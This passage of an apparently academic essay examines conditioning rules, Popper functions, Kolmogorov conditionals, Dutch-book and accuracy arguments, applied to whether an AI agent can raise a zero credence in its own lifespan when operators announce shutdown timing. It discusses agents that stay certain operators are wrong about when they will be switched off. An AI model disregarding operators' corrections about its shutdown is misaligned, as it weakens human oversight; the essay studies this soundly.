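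Jeffrey's rule makes it easier to avoid a credence of zero, because the agent need not become certain that it performed action b. An agent that thinks its command may have misfired keeps a little credence in the lifespan. So a Jeffrey conditioner can deny the second step of the argument, that performing b makes the credence zero. But it has to accept the fourth step, because if its credence did reach zero, ordinary evidence would not raise it.

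### Popper functions

Karl Popper proposed a more thorough change in 1955. On the usual approach, an agent's unconditional probabilities come first and its conditional probabilities are ratios of them. Popper reversed the order. A Popper function takes any two propositions A and B and returns a number P(A|B), and unconditional probabilities are defined from these numbers. One of its axioms is a multiplication rule:

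P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C)

Without the background condition C, the rule is P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B). If P(B) is above 0, dividing both sides by it gives P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B). If P(B) is 0, both sides of the rule are 0 whatever the value of P(A|B), so the rule is satisfied but the ratio is undefined. The agent then has to supply the value of P(A|B).

Easwaran's 2019 handbook chapter *Conditional Probabilities* explains how these functions handle propositions with probability zero. Philosophers call a proposition abnormal if everything, including its own negation, has probability 1 conditional on it, and normal otherwise. Contradictions are always abnormal. Conditional on a normal proposition, the agent has an ordinary set of probabilities. A proposition can have probability zero and still be normal. In Easwaran's example, A has probability 1/2 and B has probability 0. If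 "A and B" and "B but not A" are both normal, then P(A|B) can have any value.

The grid agent could use this when its timer fails. Before the failure it might have these credences:

- It is certain that its life will have length 2, so lengths 3 and 4 both have probability zero.
- Conditional on still running after timestep 2, it gives length 3 a probability of 0.7 and length 4 a probability of 0.3.

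When it finds itself still running, it moves to the second set of numbers, and its credence in length 3 goes from 0 to 0.7. In effect it had a spare set of probabilities for use when the first set failed. (A list of such sets, ordered by priority, is called a lexicographic probability.)

An agent like this still follows the third step of Thornley's argument, since its new credence in each proposition is its old credence in that proposition given the evidence. But it denies the fourth step, that conditioning never raises a zero. The agent can raise a credence from zero only by learning something that itself had probability zero. If the evidence had any positive probability, the multiplication rule yields the ratio and the proof still holds.

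In the case of God's voice, a sensible agent will give some credence to hearing a voice that claims to be God and names a lifespan, if only because someone might be tricking it. The voice then has positive probability, so a Popper function leaves the credence in that lifespan at zero. The same is true of a message from the operators. Popper functions therefore help an agent that survives past the time by which it was certain it would be dead, but not one that is only told, however reliably, that it is wrong.

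Easwaran answers the charge of stubbornness in a way that might seem to cover this case. If propositions with probability zero can be evidence, the agent can recover by learning one, so the ratio definition was wrong. If they can't, he argues, it isn't very stubborn to refuse to give such a proposition a high credence on other evidence. He has in mind propositions like a dart landing exactly on the line that bisects a board, which may be too precise for anyone to observe.

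This is a good answer for darts, but it seems much weaker for lifespans, because being shut down after ten timesteps is not an infinitely precise event. An agent may never observe its own shutdown, but its operators can tell it when they plan to switch it off and show it the timer. An agent that remained certain they were wrong would be stubborn in the ordinary sense.

Easwaran raises an objection to a common defence of regularity. Lewis wanted to give very improbable propositions infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Easwaran shows that these are almost as hard to raise by conditioning as zero. If A has an infinitesimal credence and the evidence has an ordinary positive one, A's credence is still infinitesimal or zero after the update. An agent with an infinitesimal credence in a lifespan would technically have given it a positive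 probability, but such evidence would never raise it even to one in a trillion.

Popper functions also can't undo what the agent has already learned for certain. Suppose the agent conditions on A and later receives not-A as evidence. Its credences are now conditional on "A and not-A", a contradiction, so everything gets probability 1. As Easwaran says, this leaves the agent's degrees of belief unusable. An agent that became certain it had performed b, and then learned it had performed a, would be in this position. It would have to withdraw the earlier certainty before it could update, and Popper's rules contain no way to do that.

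### Kolmogorov's conditional distributions

Andrei Kolmogorov, whose axioms most mathematicians use for probability, gave the ratio definition in the first chapter of his book on the subject. In the fifth chapter he gave a second definition, for cases where the evidence has probability zero, which makes conditional probability depend on a partition as well as on the evidence. A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true, such as the possible readings of an instrument.

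Kolmogorov's main requirement is that an agent's probabilities for H given each possible reading, weighted by how likely the readings are, must average to its present probability for H. The same must hold within any range of readings. The average is a weighted sum when there are finitely many readings and an integral when they form a continuous range.

Suppose a quantity X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. There are too many values in this range for each to have a positive probability, so the agent gives X = 0.37 a credence of 0. The agent then reads 0.37 on an instrument that measures X exactly. Given that reading, the natural conditional distribution puts all of its probability on 0.37, so the agent's credence in X = 0.37 rises from 0 to 1.

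This meets the requirement. Before the reading, the probability that X is below 0.5 was 0.5. After the reading, it will be 1 if the value is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Since half of the possible values are below 0.5, the average of these later probabilities is also 0.5.

Real instruments round their readings. If a reading of 0.37 means that X is anywhere from 0.365 to 0.375, the reading had a probability of 0.01 and ordinary conditioning applies. The agent becomes certain that X is in that interval, but its credence that X is exactly 0.37 stays at zero. So the jump from 0 to 1 needs more precision than any physical instrument has.

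Some philosophers and statisticians dislike the dependence on a partition. The standard example is the Borel paradox, in which someone learns that a random point on a globe lies on a particular circle through the poles. If this answers the question of which line of longitude the point is on, the probability that the point lies within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/2, because that band covers half of the globe's surface. But the same circle could be the equator of a different coordinate system. If the question was about latitude in that system, every part of the circle is equally likely, and the probability that the point lies within 30 degrees of the original equator is 1/3.

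Easwaran thinks this is acceptable, because an experiment's evidence is always one of several possible results, which its design settles. He also prefers Kolmogorov's approach to Popper's for scientific purposes, because it avoids a problem that arises if conditional probability depends only on the two propositions. With infinitely many possible results, an agent can then know before an experiment that its credence in some hypothesis will rise, whatever the outcome is.

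Like Popper functions, Kolmogorov's definition denies the fourth step of Thornley's argument but not the third. It gives very little guidance about lifespans, however, because the averaging requirement settles the conditional distributions only up to a set of readings with total probability zero. For X, this means they must behave sensibly for almost every value. But trajectory-lengths are whole numbers, so if the grid agent gives zero probability to every length above 2, those lengths together have probability zero. The requirement therefore doesn't constrain what the agent believes after learning "still running after timestep 2". The agent may move to 0.7 for length 3, to 0.01, or to any other probability without changing the average.

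### Replacing the model

People often abandon probabilities of zero much less formally. An engineer might use a model in which an off-switch always works because this simplifies the calculations, without meaning the assumption to be permanent. When the switch fails, the engineer replaces the model with one that includes a failure rate, rather than conditioning on the failure or looking up a conditional distribution.

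In a passage that Easwaran quotes, Skyrms suggested that some changes of belief may need "external rules" because conditioning doesn't treat them properly. Easwaran says that an agent who has to give up a certainty may need an alternative to conditioning. He points to the theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. It deals with beliefs that an agent simply has or lacks, and with how the agent should give some of them up when new information contradicts them. Makinson has since used the theory to explain why it can be useful to go beyond the ratio rule for conditional probability.

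Replacing the model means rejecting the third step of Thornley's argument, that a competent agent updates by conditioning. It is also the only one of these methods that clearly helps with God's voice, because the agent can replace its model even if hearing the voice had a probability above zero. It can notice that the model is doing badly, perhaps because it has to explain away one reliable report after another as a mistake, and stop using it. We would probably expect a sensible agent to do this if its operators kept telling it that its timer was broken.

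It is hard to say when the agent should replace its model. Improbable things happen all the time, so an agent that discarded its model after every surprise would never learn much. But if it waited for an event to which its model gave probability zero, it would ignore the operators' messages. The agent also needs a way to choose credences for the new model, since its old credences don't supply them. And a defense of any departure from conditioning has to answer the Dutch-book argument that Thornley relies on.

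On a betting account of credence, an agent that prices every bet using its model's probabilities has a credence of zero in anything the model gives probability zero, even if it is prepared to replace the model and wouldn't keep that credence for long. Someone could reply that its true credence was some small number that the model left out, but on this account that would be true only if the agent's bets before the replacement reflected that number.

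The order of events in Thornley's story therefore matters. God names the lifespan first and offers the bet afterwards, so an agent that replaced its model when it heard the voice would have a good reason to refuse. If the offer came first, the agent would still give the lifespan zero credence, and the bet would have an expected value of zero. Being able to recover later would not protect the agent from a bet it had already accepted.

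## The Dutch-book argument for conditioning

One of Thornley's two reasons for expecting competent agents to condition is an argument that David Lewis devised and Paul Teller first reported in print in 1973. An agent that plans to update in any way other than conditioning will accept a series of bets, some before the evidence arrives and some after, that together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book, or a Dutch strategy. The agent's credences can obey the axioms throughout, unlike in the weather example, and the loss comes from how they change.

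### How the bets work

Skyrms, in *Coherence*, explains the idea in terms of conditional bets. A bet on H conditional on E is off if E is false, and the agent gets its money back. The agent can make this bet now at its current rate, P(H|E), or it can set money aside and bet on H after learning E, at whatever credence it then has. If its planned credence differs from P(H|E), it has two prices for the same bet, and a bookmaker can buy from the agent at the lower price and sell to the agent at the higher one.

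*What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) sets out the argument's three assumptions about evidence: the agent learns some proposition for certain, the propositions it might learn form a partition, and it already has a credence in each of them. The bookmaker must know how the agent plans to update, but otherwise needs to know no more than the agent.

Take the agent that might receive a message telling it to start a long task. Its credence that the message will come is 0.3, and its credence in length 2 given the message is 0.8, so its credence in both together is 0.24. Suppose it plans to raise its credence in length 2 only to 0.5 if the message comes. Before then, the bookmaker sells it three tickets:

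- For £24, a ticket that pays £100 if the message comes and the length is 2.
- For £56, a ticket that pays £80 if the message doesn't come.
- For £9, a ticket that pays £30 if the message comes.

All three prices are fair by the agent's credences, and they add up to £89. If no message comes, the agent collects £80 and has lost £9. If the message comes, the agent collects £30, and the bookmaker offers it £50 for a ticket that pays £100 if the length is 2. The agent's credence in length 2 is now 0.5, so this price is fair too. The agent has then received £80 in all. It will collect whatever it owes on the ticket it sold from the one it bought for £24, so it has again lost £9.

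The £24 and £56 tickets together make up the conditional bet, since they cost £80 and the agent gets £80 back if no message comes. The £9 ticket is a side bet. Without it, the agent would lose £30 if the message came and break even otherwise. Armendt (1993) notes in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* that the side bet turns a loss that depends on one outcome into a sure loss.

The loss equals the stake, times the gap between the planned credence and P(H|E), times P(E). Here it is £100 × 0.3 × 0.3 = £9. If the planned credence is too high instead of too low, the bookmaker reverses the bets.

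### An agent that revives a zero

Now suppose an agent gives length l a credence of zero and gives a credence of 0.1 to E, an announcement by its operators that its life will have length l. If it conditioned on E, its credence in l would stay at zero. But it plans to raise it to 0.2, perhaps because the operators are usually right about such things. The bookmaker proposes these bets:

1. Before the announcement, the agent sells, for nothing, a ticket that pays £100 if l and E are both true.
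2. It also buys, for £2, a ticket that pays £20 if E is true.
3. If E occurs, it pays £20 for a ticket that pays £100 if l is true.

Each bet is fair by the agent's credences when it makes it.

| What happens | Ticket on l and E, sold for nothing | Ticket on E, bought for £2 | Ticket on l, bought for £20 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E false | £0 | −£2 | no bet | −£2 |
| E true, l false | £0 | +£18 | −£20 | −£2 |
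| E true, l true | −£100 | +£18 | +£80 | −£2 |

An agent might turn down a bet if it expects neither to gain nor to lose from it. But Michael Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, shows that the bookmaker can improve the terms of every bet and still win. Suppose the bookmaker pays a penny for the ticket on l and E and charges a penny less for each of the others. The agent now expects to gain from every bet, but it loses £1.98 if E is false and £1.97 if E is true.

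Lewis's argument implies that an agent with a credence of zero in l should keep that credence, however strongly later evidence supports l. This is awkward for Thornley, who thinks an agent that can never raise a credence from zero is incompetent. The argument counts against the agent that does raise it. It supports the premise that competent agents condition, but the case against the agent that stays at zero has to rest on the ruinous bets that agent would take.

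The agent would also have avoided the loss if it had initially given l and E together a credence of 0.02, because it would then have charged £2 for the ticket on l and E and broken even. Instead it gave them a credence of zero and charged nothing, while planning to give l a credence of 0.2 if E occurs. This zero credence conflicts with the plan, and the bets don't show which of them is wrong. An agent that already has the zero credence can only give up the plan, but a designer still choosing the agent's initial credences can change the zero.

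### Why conditioners avoid the loss

Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that no series of bets of this kind can guarantee a loss to an agent that obeys the axioms and updates by conditioning. In the £2 example, such an agent would accept the tickets on offer before the announcement, but would pay nothing for the ticket on l afterwards. It then loses £2 if E is false, but gains £18 if E is true and l is false.

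If E and l are both true, the conditioner loses £82. The agent was certain this wouldn't happen, so it did nothing wrong by its own credences. But someone who thought l more than 20% likely given the announcement would expect reviving the zero to lose less from then on than conditioning.

Rescorla outlines Skyrms's proof. Suppose a bookmaker had a series of bets that was certain to cost a conditioner money. Before the evidence arrives, the conditioner can consider committing to accept whatever later bet it will find acceptable at the time. The value it now expects from this commitment is the average of the values it would expect after each possible piece of evidence, weighted by the probability of that evidence. None of those later expected values is negative, so the average isn't either. The conditioner would therefore accept the commitment now, along with the opening bets. But then a package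 that was certain to lose money would have an expected value of at least zero, which is impossible.

This average is different for the agent that revives its zero. After hearing E, the agent considers £20 a fair price for the ticket on l. Before hearing E, it expects to lose £2 by committing to buy that ticket, because it thinks there is a 0.1 chance that it will spend £20 on something worthless.

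Skyrms extended the argument to Jeffrey conditioning, which handles uncertain evidence, with a story about someone who sees a jellybean in dim light before learning its true colour. The bookmaker can settle bets on the colour because the later observation reveals it. Jeffrey conditioners avoid a sure loss in this setting, and they too leave any probability that was already zero at zero.

Lewis and Skyrms assumed that every piece of evidence the agent might receive has a positive probability. Rescorla's theorems use Kolmogorov's conditional distributions to cover evidence with probability zero as well. A bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss if and only if the agent's plan violates Kolmogorov's averaging requirement.

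That requirement doesn't determine what the agent should believe after evidence with probability zero. The formula for the loss gives the same result, since the loss is zero when P(E) is zero. The grid agent whose timer fails can therefore raise its credence in length 3 from zero without exposing itself to a sure loss. It can't do this after a message to which it had given positive probability. Rescorla notes that McGee proved similar results in 1994 for Popper functions, for an agent that will learn one of finitely many propositions.

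These theorems also assumed that what the agent learns is true. This is a strong assumption, because agents can be certain of things that are false. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* drops this assumption for ordinary conditioning, and Rescorla's *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* drops it for Kolmogorov's version.

### Agents without a plan

Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker can't guarantee a profit unless the agent is committed in advance to a particular way of breaking the rule. Lewis accepted that he needed to know what the agent would do instead of conditioning. A bookmaker who can't tell whether the agent's new credence will be above or below P(H|E) doesn't know whether to buy or sell. Gallow adds in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that an agent that picks its new credences at random avoids the Dutch book altogether.

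According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bookmaker can sometimes add a side bet to cover the possibility that the agent doesn't follow its plan. But this works only if the agent has some definite probability of shifting its credences in a particular way. The encyclopedia concludes that the argument supports only the weaker rule that agents shouldn't plan on a fixed departure from conditioning. An agent with no plan at all would satisfy this rule. Someone who abandons a failing model and works out what to believe next may well have had no plan.

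### Evidence that overlaps

Another reply is that possible pieces of evidence don't always form a partition. Gallow shows that when they overlap, a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for an agent that does condition.

Suppose an agent gives lengths 1, 2 and 3 a credence of 1/3 each. It knows it will learn either that its length isn't 3 or that its length isn't 1. Both are true if the length is 2. Whichever it learns, conditioning on it raises its credence in length 2 to 1/2. So before it learns either, it will sell for £20 a ticket that pays £60 if the length is 2. Afterwards it will buy an identical ticket for £30, and so lose £10 whatever its length is.

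This example has the structure of the Monty Hall problem and has a natural solution. If the operators send the news as a message, the agent learns which message they sent as well as its content, and the two possible messages do form a partition. Suppose the operators choose between them at random when the length is 2. Then the probability that the length is 2 and they say "not 3" is 1/6, and the probability that the length is 1 and they say "not 3" is 1/3. When the agent conditions on having received this message, its credence in length 2 stays at 1/3, so it doesn't buy the ticket back at a higher price.

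An agent that reads its evidence as text can normally do this. But Gallow argues that some evidence does overlap. For example, an agent's background theory can affect what it learns from an experience, and the agent may not be able to tell exactly what it has learned. In such cases, someone who accepts that rational agents avoid sure losses has to give up conditioning as a rule that depends only on the agent's prior credences and evidence.

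Having no plan or having overlapping evidence does little to protect an agent that raises a credence from zero, because that credence can only move upwards. The bookmaker can buy a £100 ticket on l from the agent for nothing and wait. If the agent's credence in l ever rises to 0.2, the bookmaker sells it an identical ticket for £20, so the tickets cancel out and the agent has lost £20. If its credence never rises, the agent still hasn't gained anything. The bookmaker doesn't need to know when or how far the credence will rise, or what the agent might learn in the meantime.

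This result is weaker than Lewis's, since the agent may never revive the zero. It also requires the agent to be willing to give away a ticket it thinks is worthless. If the bookmaker paid even a penny for it, the agent would have a chance of gaining a penny. Still, these bets can cost the agent money and can't make it any, so having no plan doesn't completely protect the agent.

### Two times and two people

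David Christensen questioned whether losing money over time shows any irrationality. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller 2022) describes his comparison with two people whose credences differ. Suppose one member of a couple has credence 0.6 in rain and the other has credence 0.4. A bookmaker sells the first a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and the second a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't, for 60p each. If the couple share a bank account, they are certain to lose 20p.

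Any series of bets against someone's earlier and later credences could also be made against two people who hold those credences at the same time. Two people can disagree about the weather without either being irrational. Christensen asks why it should be any worse for one person to have different credences on Monday and Tuesday.

Ending up with a losing set of bets isn't in itself irrational. Gallow gives the example of someone with credence 0.6 in a proposition who buys a £1 ticket on it for 60p. New evidence then lowers their credence to 0.4, and they buy a £1 ticket against it for 60p. They will lose 20p whatever happens, but they may have responded well to the evidence. A bookmaker who knew no more than they did couldn't have counted on the loss, because the evidence might have raised their credence instead.

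This helps to answer Christensen when the agent has a plan. In Lewis's argument, the bookmaker can work out the loss before any evidence arrives, using facts about the agent at that time. Armendt distinguishes a change of mind from a divided mind, in which someone gives the same option two different values at once. The agent in the £2 example seems closer to a divided mind, because it already has one price for a bet on l conditional on E and a plan to bet at another. When a couple disagree about rain, neither person has this conflict.

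But this answer depends on the agent's plan. If an agent intends to keep its zero, hears the operators' announcement and then changes its mind, it never had two prices for the bet at the same time. On Christensen's view it is no worse than the couple, and Lewis's argument alone seems unable to show otherwise.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher made a different objection, that an agent who sees the loss coming can refuse the opening bets. This prevents the sure loss, but the agent in the £2 example would still buy the ticket on l after the announcement if someone offered it. Before the announcement, it expects that purchase to cost £2 whether or not it took the earlier tickets, so refusing them doesn't remove the conflict between its present credences and its plan.

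### The Reflection principle

In 1984, van Fraassen showed that the same kind of argument supports a much less plausible rule. Under his Reflection principle, an agent's present credence in A, given that it will later have credence r in A, must be r. In other words, the agent must treat its later self as an expert. If it doesn't, a bookmaker can guarantee it a loss.

There are good reasons not to trust one's later self. William Talbott imagined a woman who is almost certain that she had spaghetti last night. She has it about one night in ten, and a year from now she will have forgotten this dinner and will have credence 0.1 that she ate spaghetti that night. Reflection requires her current credence to be 0.1, given that her later credence will be 0.1, but she obviously shouldn't doubt what she ate last night. A bookmaker could still sell her a £1 ticket on the spaghetti for 99p today and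 buy it back for 10p next year.

In Christensen's example, someone has taken a drug that will soon make him believe he can fly. He shouldn't conclude that he will probably be able to fly. Maher (1992) makes a similar point in *Diachronic Rationality* about someone who might become sure, after ten drinks, that they can drive safely.

If these people are reasonable, being open to a loss over time doesn't always show that someone's present credences are at fault. Some philosophers conclude that all such arguments must be flawed, including Lewis's, as Rescorla (2016) explains in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. Others look for a difference between the two cases. Rachael Briggs proposed that the bets against someone who plans to depart from conditioning lose that person money in every possible world, while the bets against someone who violates Reflection do so only in worlds where that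 person has the credences they actually have. On this view, violating Reflection shows only self-doubt. Anna Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that this test counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherent, and the dispute remains open.

The spaghetti example suggests that the £2 loss shows only that the agent's credence of zero conflicts with its later credence of 0.2, not that the later credence is mistaken. The woman's earlier and later credences also conflict, but the problem is with her memory, and she can't fix it by doubting what she ate last night.

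Reflection would support the opposite conclusion. If the agent trusted its later self, a 0.1 chance of later having a credence of 0.2 in l would give it a credence of 0.02 now, rather than zero. An agent that keeps the zero has to regard the announcement as something like Christensen's drug, which will make it believe something false. That would be reasonable if the operators' messages tended to confuse it, but not if they were its best evidence about how long it would run.

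### What a designer needs from the argument

Thornley uses the argument to predict how competent agents will behave, so a designer doesn't need to settle whether every departure from conditioning is irrational. In some ways this makes the argument stronger. Christensen's comparison should not reassure the designer much, because an agent's earlier and later selves may be spending the same user's money. It may also be easier to find out what an artificial agent would do, since someone with a copy could show it the announcement and see what credence it moves to, even if the agent had never formed a plan.

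But the losses may be too small to matter much. An agent that should update to 0.8 but updates to 0.79 loses only 30p on a £100 stake when the evidence has probability 0.3. If the operators' announcement had a one-in-a-thousand probability, an agent that planned to raise its probability from zero to 0.2 in response would lose only 2p on the same stake. Few agents will meet a bookmaker who knows how they update and can offer them the right bets, so training might leave many small departures from conditioning in place.

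An agent that can't learn how long it will run may do badly at ordinary tasks, even without a bookmaker. It might start a job after its operators have told it there won't be time to finish. A designer might reasonably accept a possible loss of 2p in exchange for an agent that listens to its operators. The Dutch-book argument therefore gives only limited support to the prediction that competent agents never raise a probability from zero.

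A designer could avoid this trade-off by giving l a positive credence from the start. The agent could then learn from the announcement by conditioning and avoid the sure loss. This is a good reason to build agents without zeros, but it doesn't show that every competent agent must condition. An agent with a zero might still be competent enough to deploy if it was ready to abandon the zero when its operators corrected it.

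## Accuracy arguments for conditioning, and what they say about zero

Thornley's second reason for expecting competent agents to condition concerns accuracy rather than money. An agent that plans to condition expects its credences to end up closer to the truth than they would under any other plan. Graham Oddie argued for this in 1997, and in *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), Greaves and Wallace proved the version later writers have built on.

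According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), arguments of this kind set conditions on how to measure the value of having certain credences in a certain state of the world. They then apply a rule of choice from ordinary decision theory, such as maximising expected value.

### The Brier score and strict propriety

The best-known measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score. It is the sum, over all possibilities, of the squared difference between the agent's credence and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better.

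Suppose an agent's life will have length 1 or 2, and the agent has credence 0.2 in length 1 and 0.8 in length 2. If the length is 2, the agent's score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. If the length is 1, the agent's score is (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28. The agent's expected score by its own credences is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The agent would expect to do worse with any other credence. Moving to 0.9 would give it an expected score of 0.34, and becoming certain of length 2 would give it 0.40. A score is strictly proper if any agent whose credences form a probability function expects them to be less inaccurate than any others. Philosophers now most often assume strictly proper scores, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*.

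Some natural measures aren't strictly proper. If we added up the differences without squaring them, the agent would expect a score of 0.64 from keeping its credence of 0.8, but only 0.40 from becoming certain. It would expect to become more accurate by giving length 1 a credence of zero, without having learned anything.

### Choosing a plan by its expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace score both credences and plans for updating them. A plan's inaccuracy in a state is the inaccuracy of the credences the agent would have if it followed the plan after receiving the evidence it gets in that state. The agent compares plans by their expected inaccuracy, using its present credences.

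The agent that might receive a message telling it to start a long task has a credence of 0.3 that the message will come. Conditioning would move its credence in length 2 from 0.4 to 0.8 if the message came, and to about 0.23 if it didn't.

| Plan | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Condition, whether or not the message comes | 0.343 |
| Condition if no message comes, but move only to 0.5 if it does | 0.397 |
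| Keep a credence of 0.4 in length 2 whatever happens | 0.480 |

The general proof applies strict propriety to each possible piece of evidence. In the states where the message comes, the agent's present credences are 0.24 for length 2 and 0.06 for length 1. These are in the same proportion as 0.8 and 0.2, so the agent weighs the scores in these states as it would if its credences were already 0.8 and 0.2. By strict propriety, the best credences to plan for are then 0.8 and 0.2, the same credences that conditioning gives.

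With two possible lengths, a departure from conditioning after evidence E adds 2 × P(E) × (the gap in credence)² to the expected Brier score. For the second plan, this is 2 × 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.054. Because the formula squares the gap, small departures add very little. An agent that moved to 0.79 instead of 0.8 would expect a score only 0.00006 worse.

The formula also applies to the agent that plans to raise its credence in lifespan l from zero to 0.2 if its operators announce l. The agent's credence that they will announce l is 0.1, so it expects this plan to reduce its accuracy by 2 × 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.008. The expected-accuracy argument and Lewis's Dutch book therefore both imply that an agent with zero credence in a lifespan should plan to keep that credence at zero.

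The accuracy argument has a practical counterpart, which *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew and Briggs 2018) attributes to Peter Brown in 1976. Brown showed that planning to condition maximises an agent's expected utility by its present credences, whatever options it will later have to choose from. For any other plan, there is some set of options on which the agent expects to do strictly worse. This argument is probably more useful to Thornley than the accuracy one, since competence is about what an agent gets done. But it has the same limit, because an agent that is certain it won't live to timestep 10 expects no benefit from being able to learn that it will.

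### What the expected-accuracy argument assumes

Greaves and Wallace assume that the agent's present credences obey the axioms, that its evidence will be a true proposition from a known partition, and that it minimises expected inaccuracy. Some decision theorists reject rules like the last one because they think it can be rational to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. In *Taking risks and picking posteriors* (2020), Richard Pettigrew notes that the theorem fails for agents that use Lara Buchak's theory, which allows for this sort of risk aversion.

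It also matters that the agent compares whole plans in advance. Suppose it has credences of 0.8, 0 and 0.2 in lengths 1, 2 and 3, and its operators then rule out length 3. Among the credences that give length 3 zero, it could pick those with the best expected Brier score by its old credences, which are 0.9 for length 1 and 0.1 for length 2. Its credence in length 2 would then rise from zero, even though the news was no evidence for length 2. The mistake is to include the state where the length is 3, in which the agent would never have received this news.

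The argument is about plans, so it needs a further premise to cover what the agent does when the evidence arrives. Pettigrew and Briggs consider the principle that it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing unforeseen has happened. They also consider using the agent's old credences to determine what the agent should do at the later time, but they doubt that those credences still have the authority to determine this, because the old credences leave out the new evidence.

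### Dominance

Pettigrew and Briggs's own argument relies on dominance rather than on the agent's expectations. They score an agent's credences and its plan as a package, adding the agent's inaccuracy before the evidence to its inaccuracy afterwards. One package strongly dominates another if it is less inaccurate in every possible state. It weakly dominates the other if it is never more inaccurate and is less inaccurate in at least one state.

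They prove that every package whose plan departs from conditioning is strongly dominated by one whose plan is to condition. Like Greaves and Wallace, they assume that the evidence is true and comes from a partition, and that the score is strictly proper. They also assume that the score varies continuously with the agent's credences and is the sum of the scores for each proposition. Williams (2013), in *A non-pragmatic dominance argument for conditionalization*, had already given a dominance argument for conditioning.

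The agent that raises its zero credence is an example. We score three possibilities: the announcement E comes and l is true, E comes and l is false, or E doesn't come. The agent's credences in these are 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and it plans to give l a credence of 0.2 after E. We can compare this agent with a conditioner whose credences are 0.02, 0.088 and 0.892, and whose credence in l after E is therefore 0.02/0.108, or about 0.185.

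| What happens | Total Brier score: zero, then 0.2 | Total Brier score: 0.02, then condition |
|---|---|---|
| E false | 0.0200 | 0.0198 |
| E true, l false | 1.700 | 1.696 |
| E true, l true | 3.100 | 3.092 |

The conditioner does slightly better in every row. It also starts with some credence in l, as any conditioner that dominates this agent must. A conditioner that gave some credence to E but none to l would still be certain that l was false after learning E, so it would score at least 3.5 if l was true. One that gave no credence to E would score at least 2 if E occurred and l was false.

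The two accuracy arguments favor different changes. By the agent's own expectations, it should keep the zero credence and drop the plan. But every conditioner that is certain to be more accurate than the agent has given up the zero. This is because the dominance argument supports only a wide-scope rule against combining these credences with this plan. Like the Dutch book argument, it leaves open whether to change the credences or the plan.

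An agent that plans to keep its zero can avoid this conflict, as it can avoid the Dutch book, and still change its mind after the announcement. Pettigrew and Briggs accept that changing one's mind can be rational, and give the example of someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them at a small loss that afternoon.

A sceptic could also deny that accuracy summed over time matters, and Pettigrew and Briggs admit that they aren't sure how to settle this. Peter Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, go further and doubt that accuracy is the only thing that makes credences good. It seems reasonable for a designer to care about the sum over time, because an agent acts on its credences throughout its life. But the differences in the table are tiny, and it is hard to see how training would detect them.

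### A correction about evidence with probability zero

Pettigrew and Briggs also claimed that no package even weakly dominates one that obeys the axioms and updates by conditioning. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a counterexample that depends on a credence of zero.

Their definition of conditioning requires that the old credence in "H and E" equal the old credence in E times the new credence in H. If the old credence in E is zero, both sides are zero whatever the new credence is, so any response to E counts as conditioning. Suppose the grid agent is certain that it will not be running after timestep 2. It could plan to become certain that its life had length 1 if it finds itself still running. This plan is absurd, but it satisfies the definition. A plan to become certain of something true would be more accurate in that state and equally accurate in all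 the others, so it weakly dominates the absurd plan.

The mistake broke the original argument, since Pettigrew and Briggs fault a package only if some rival dominates it without being weakly dominated itself. Nielsen repairs the argument by adding a condition, named after the statistician David Blackwell, that after learning E the agent must give E a credence of 1, even if it had given E zero before. No package even weakly dominates one that obeys the axioms, updates by conditioning and meets Blackwell's condition. For every package that doesn't condition, some package that meets all three requirements strongly dominates it.

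Blackwell's condition requires the grid agent to believe that it is still running. But like Kolmogorov's averaging requirement, it doesn't determine how much longer the agent should expect to run.

### When an agent can't tell what it has learned

Many philosophers doubt that evidence always comes from a partition. Nielsen uses the assumption but says that it isn't really defensible. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives the example of someone about to turn on a radio. They might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but this could also be true without their learning it.

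One could reply that what they really learn is a proposition about their own experience. But people can miss details of their experience, such as a pause in the reporter's sentence. And small children seem to learn about the world before they have the concepts to describe their experiences.

If the agent might fail to learn a true proposition, or might learn a false one, conditioning on what it learns no longer maximises expected accuracy. Schoenfield proves that the agent maximises expected accuracy by following a different rule, which is to condition on the proposition that it learned P whenever it learns P.

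For example, suppose an agent gives lengths 1 and 2 a credence of 0.5 each. If its operators have planned length 2, it has a 50% chance of finding a note of this in their log. Otherwise it learns nothing. In that case, ordinary conditioning leaves its credence in length 2 at 0.5, while Schoenfield's rule has it condition on having learned nothing, which lowers that credence to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Its expected Brier score is 0.375 under ordinary conditioning and 0.333 under Schoenfield's rule.

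This is sensible if the agent can tell that it has learned nothing. But an agent might read the note without registering it, or be unsure exactly what it learned. Under Schoenfield's rule, an agent that learns P must become certain that it learned P. Externalists, who think we can't always tell what our evidence is, will find that hard to accept.

Schoenfield considers three replies:

- Perhaps every rational agent is certain that it will learn a proposition if and only if it is true. The two rules then agree, but the agent still becomes certain of what it learned, so this doesn't help the externalist.
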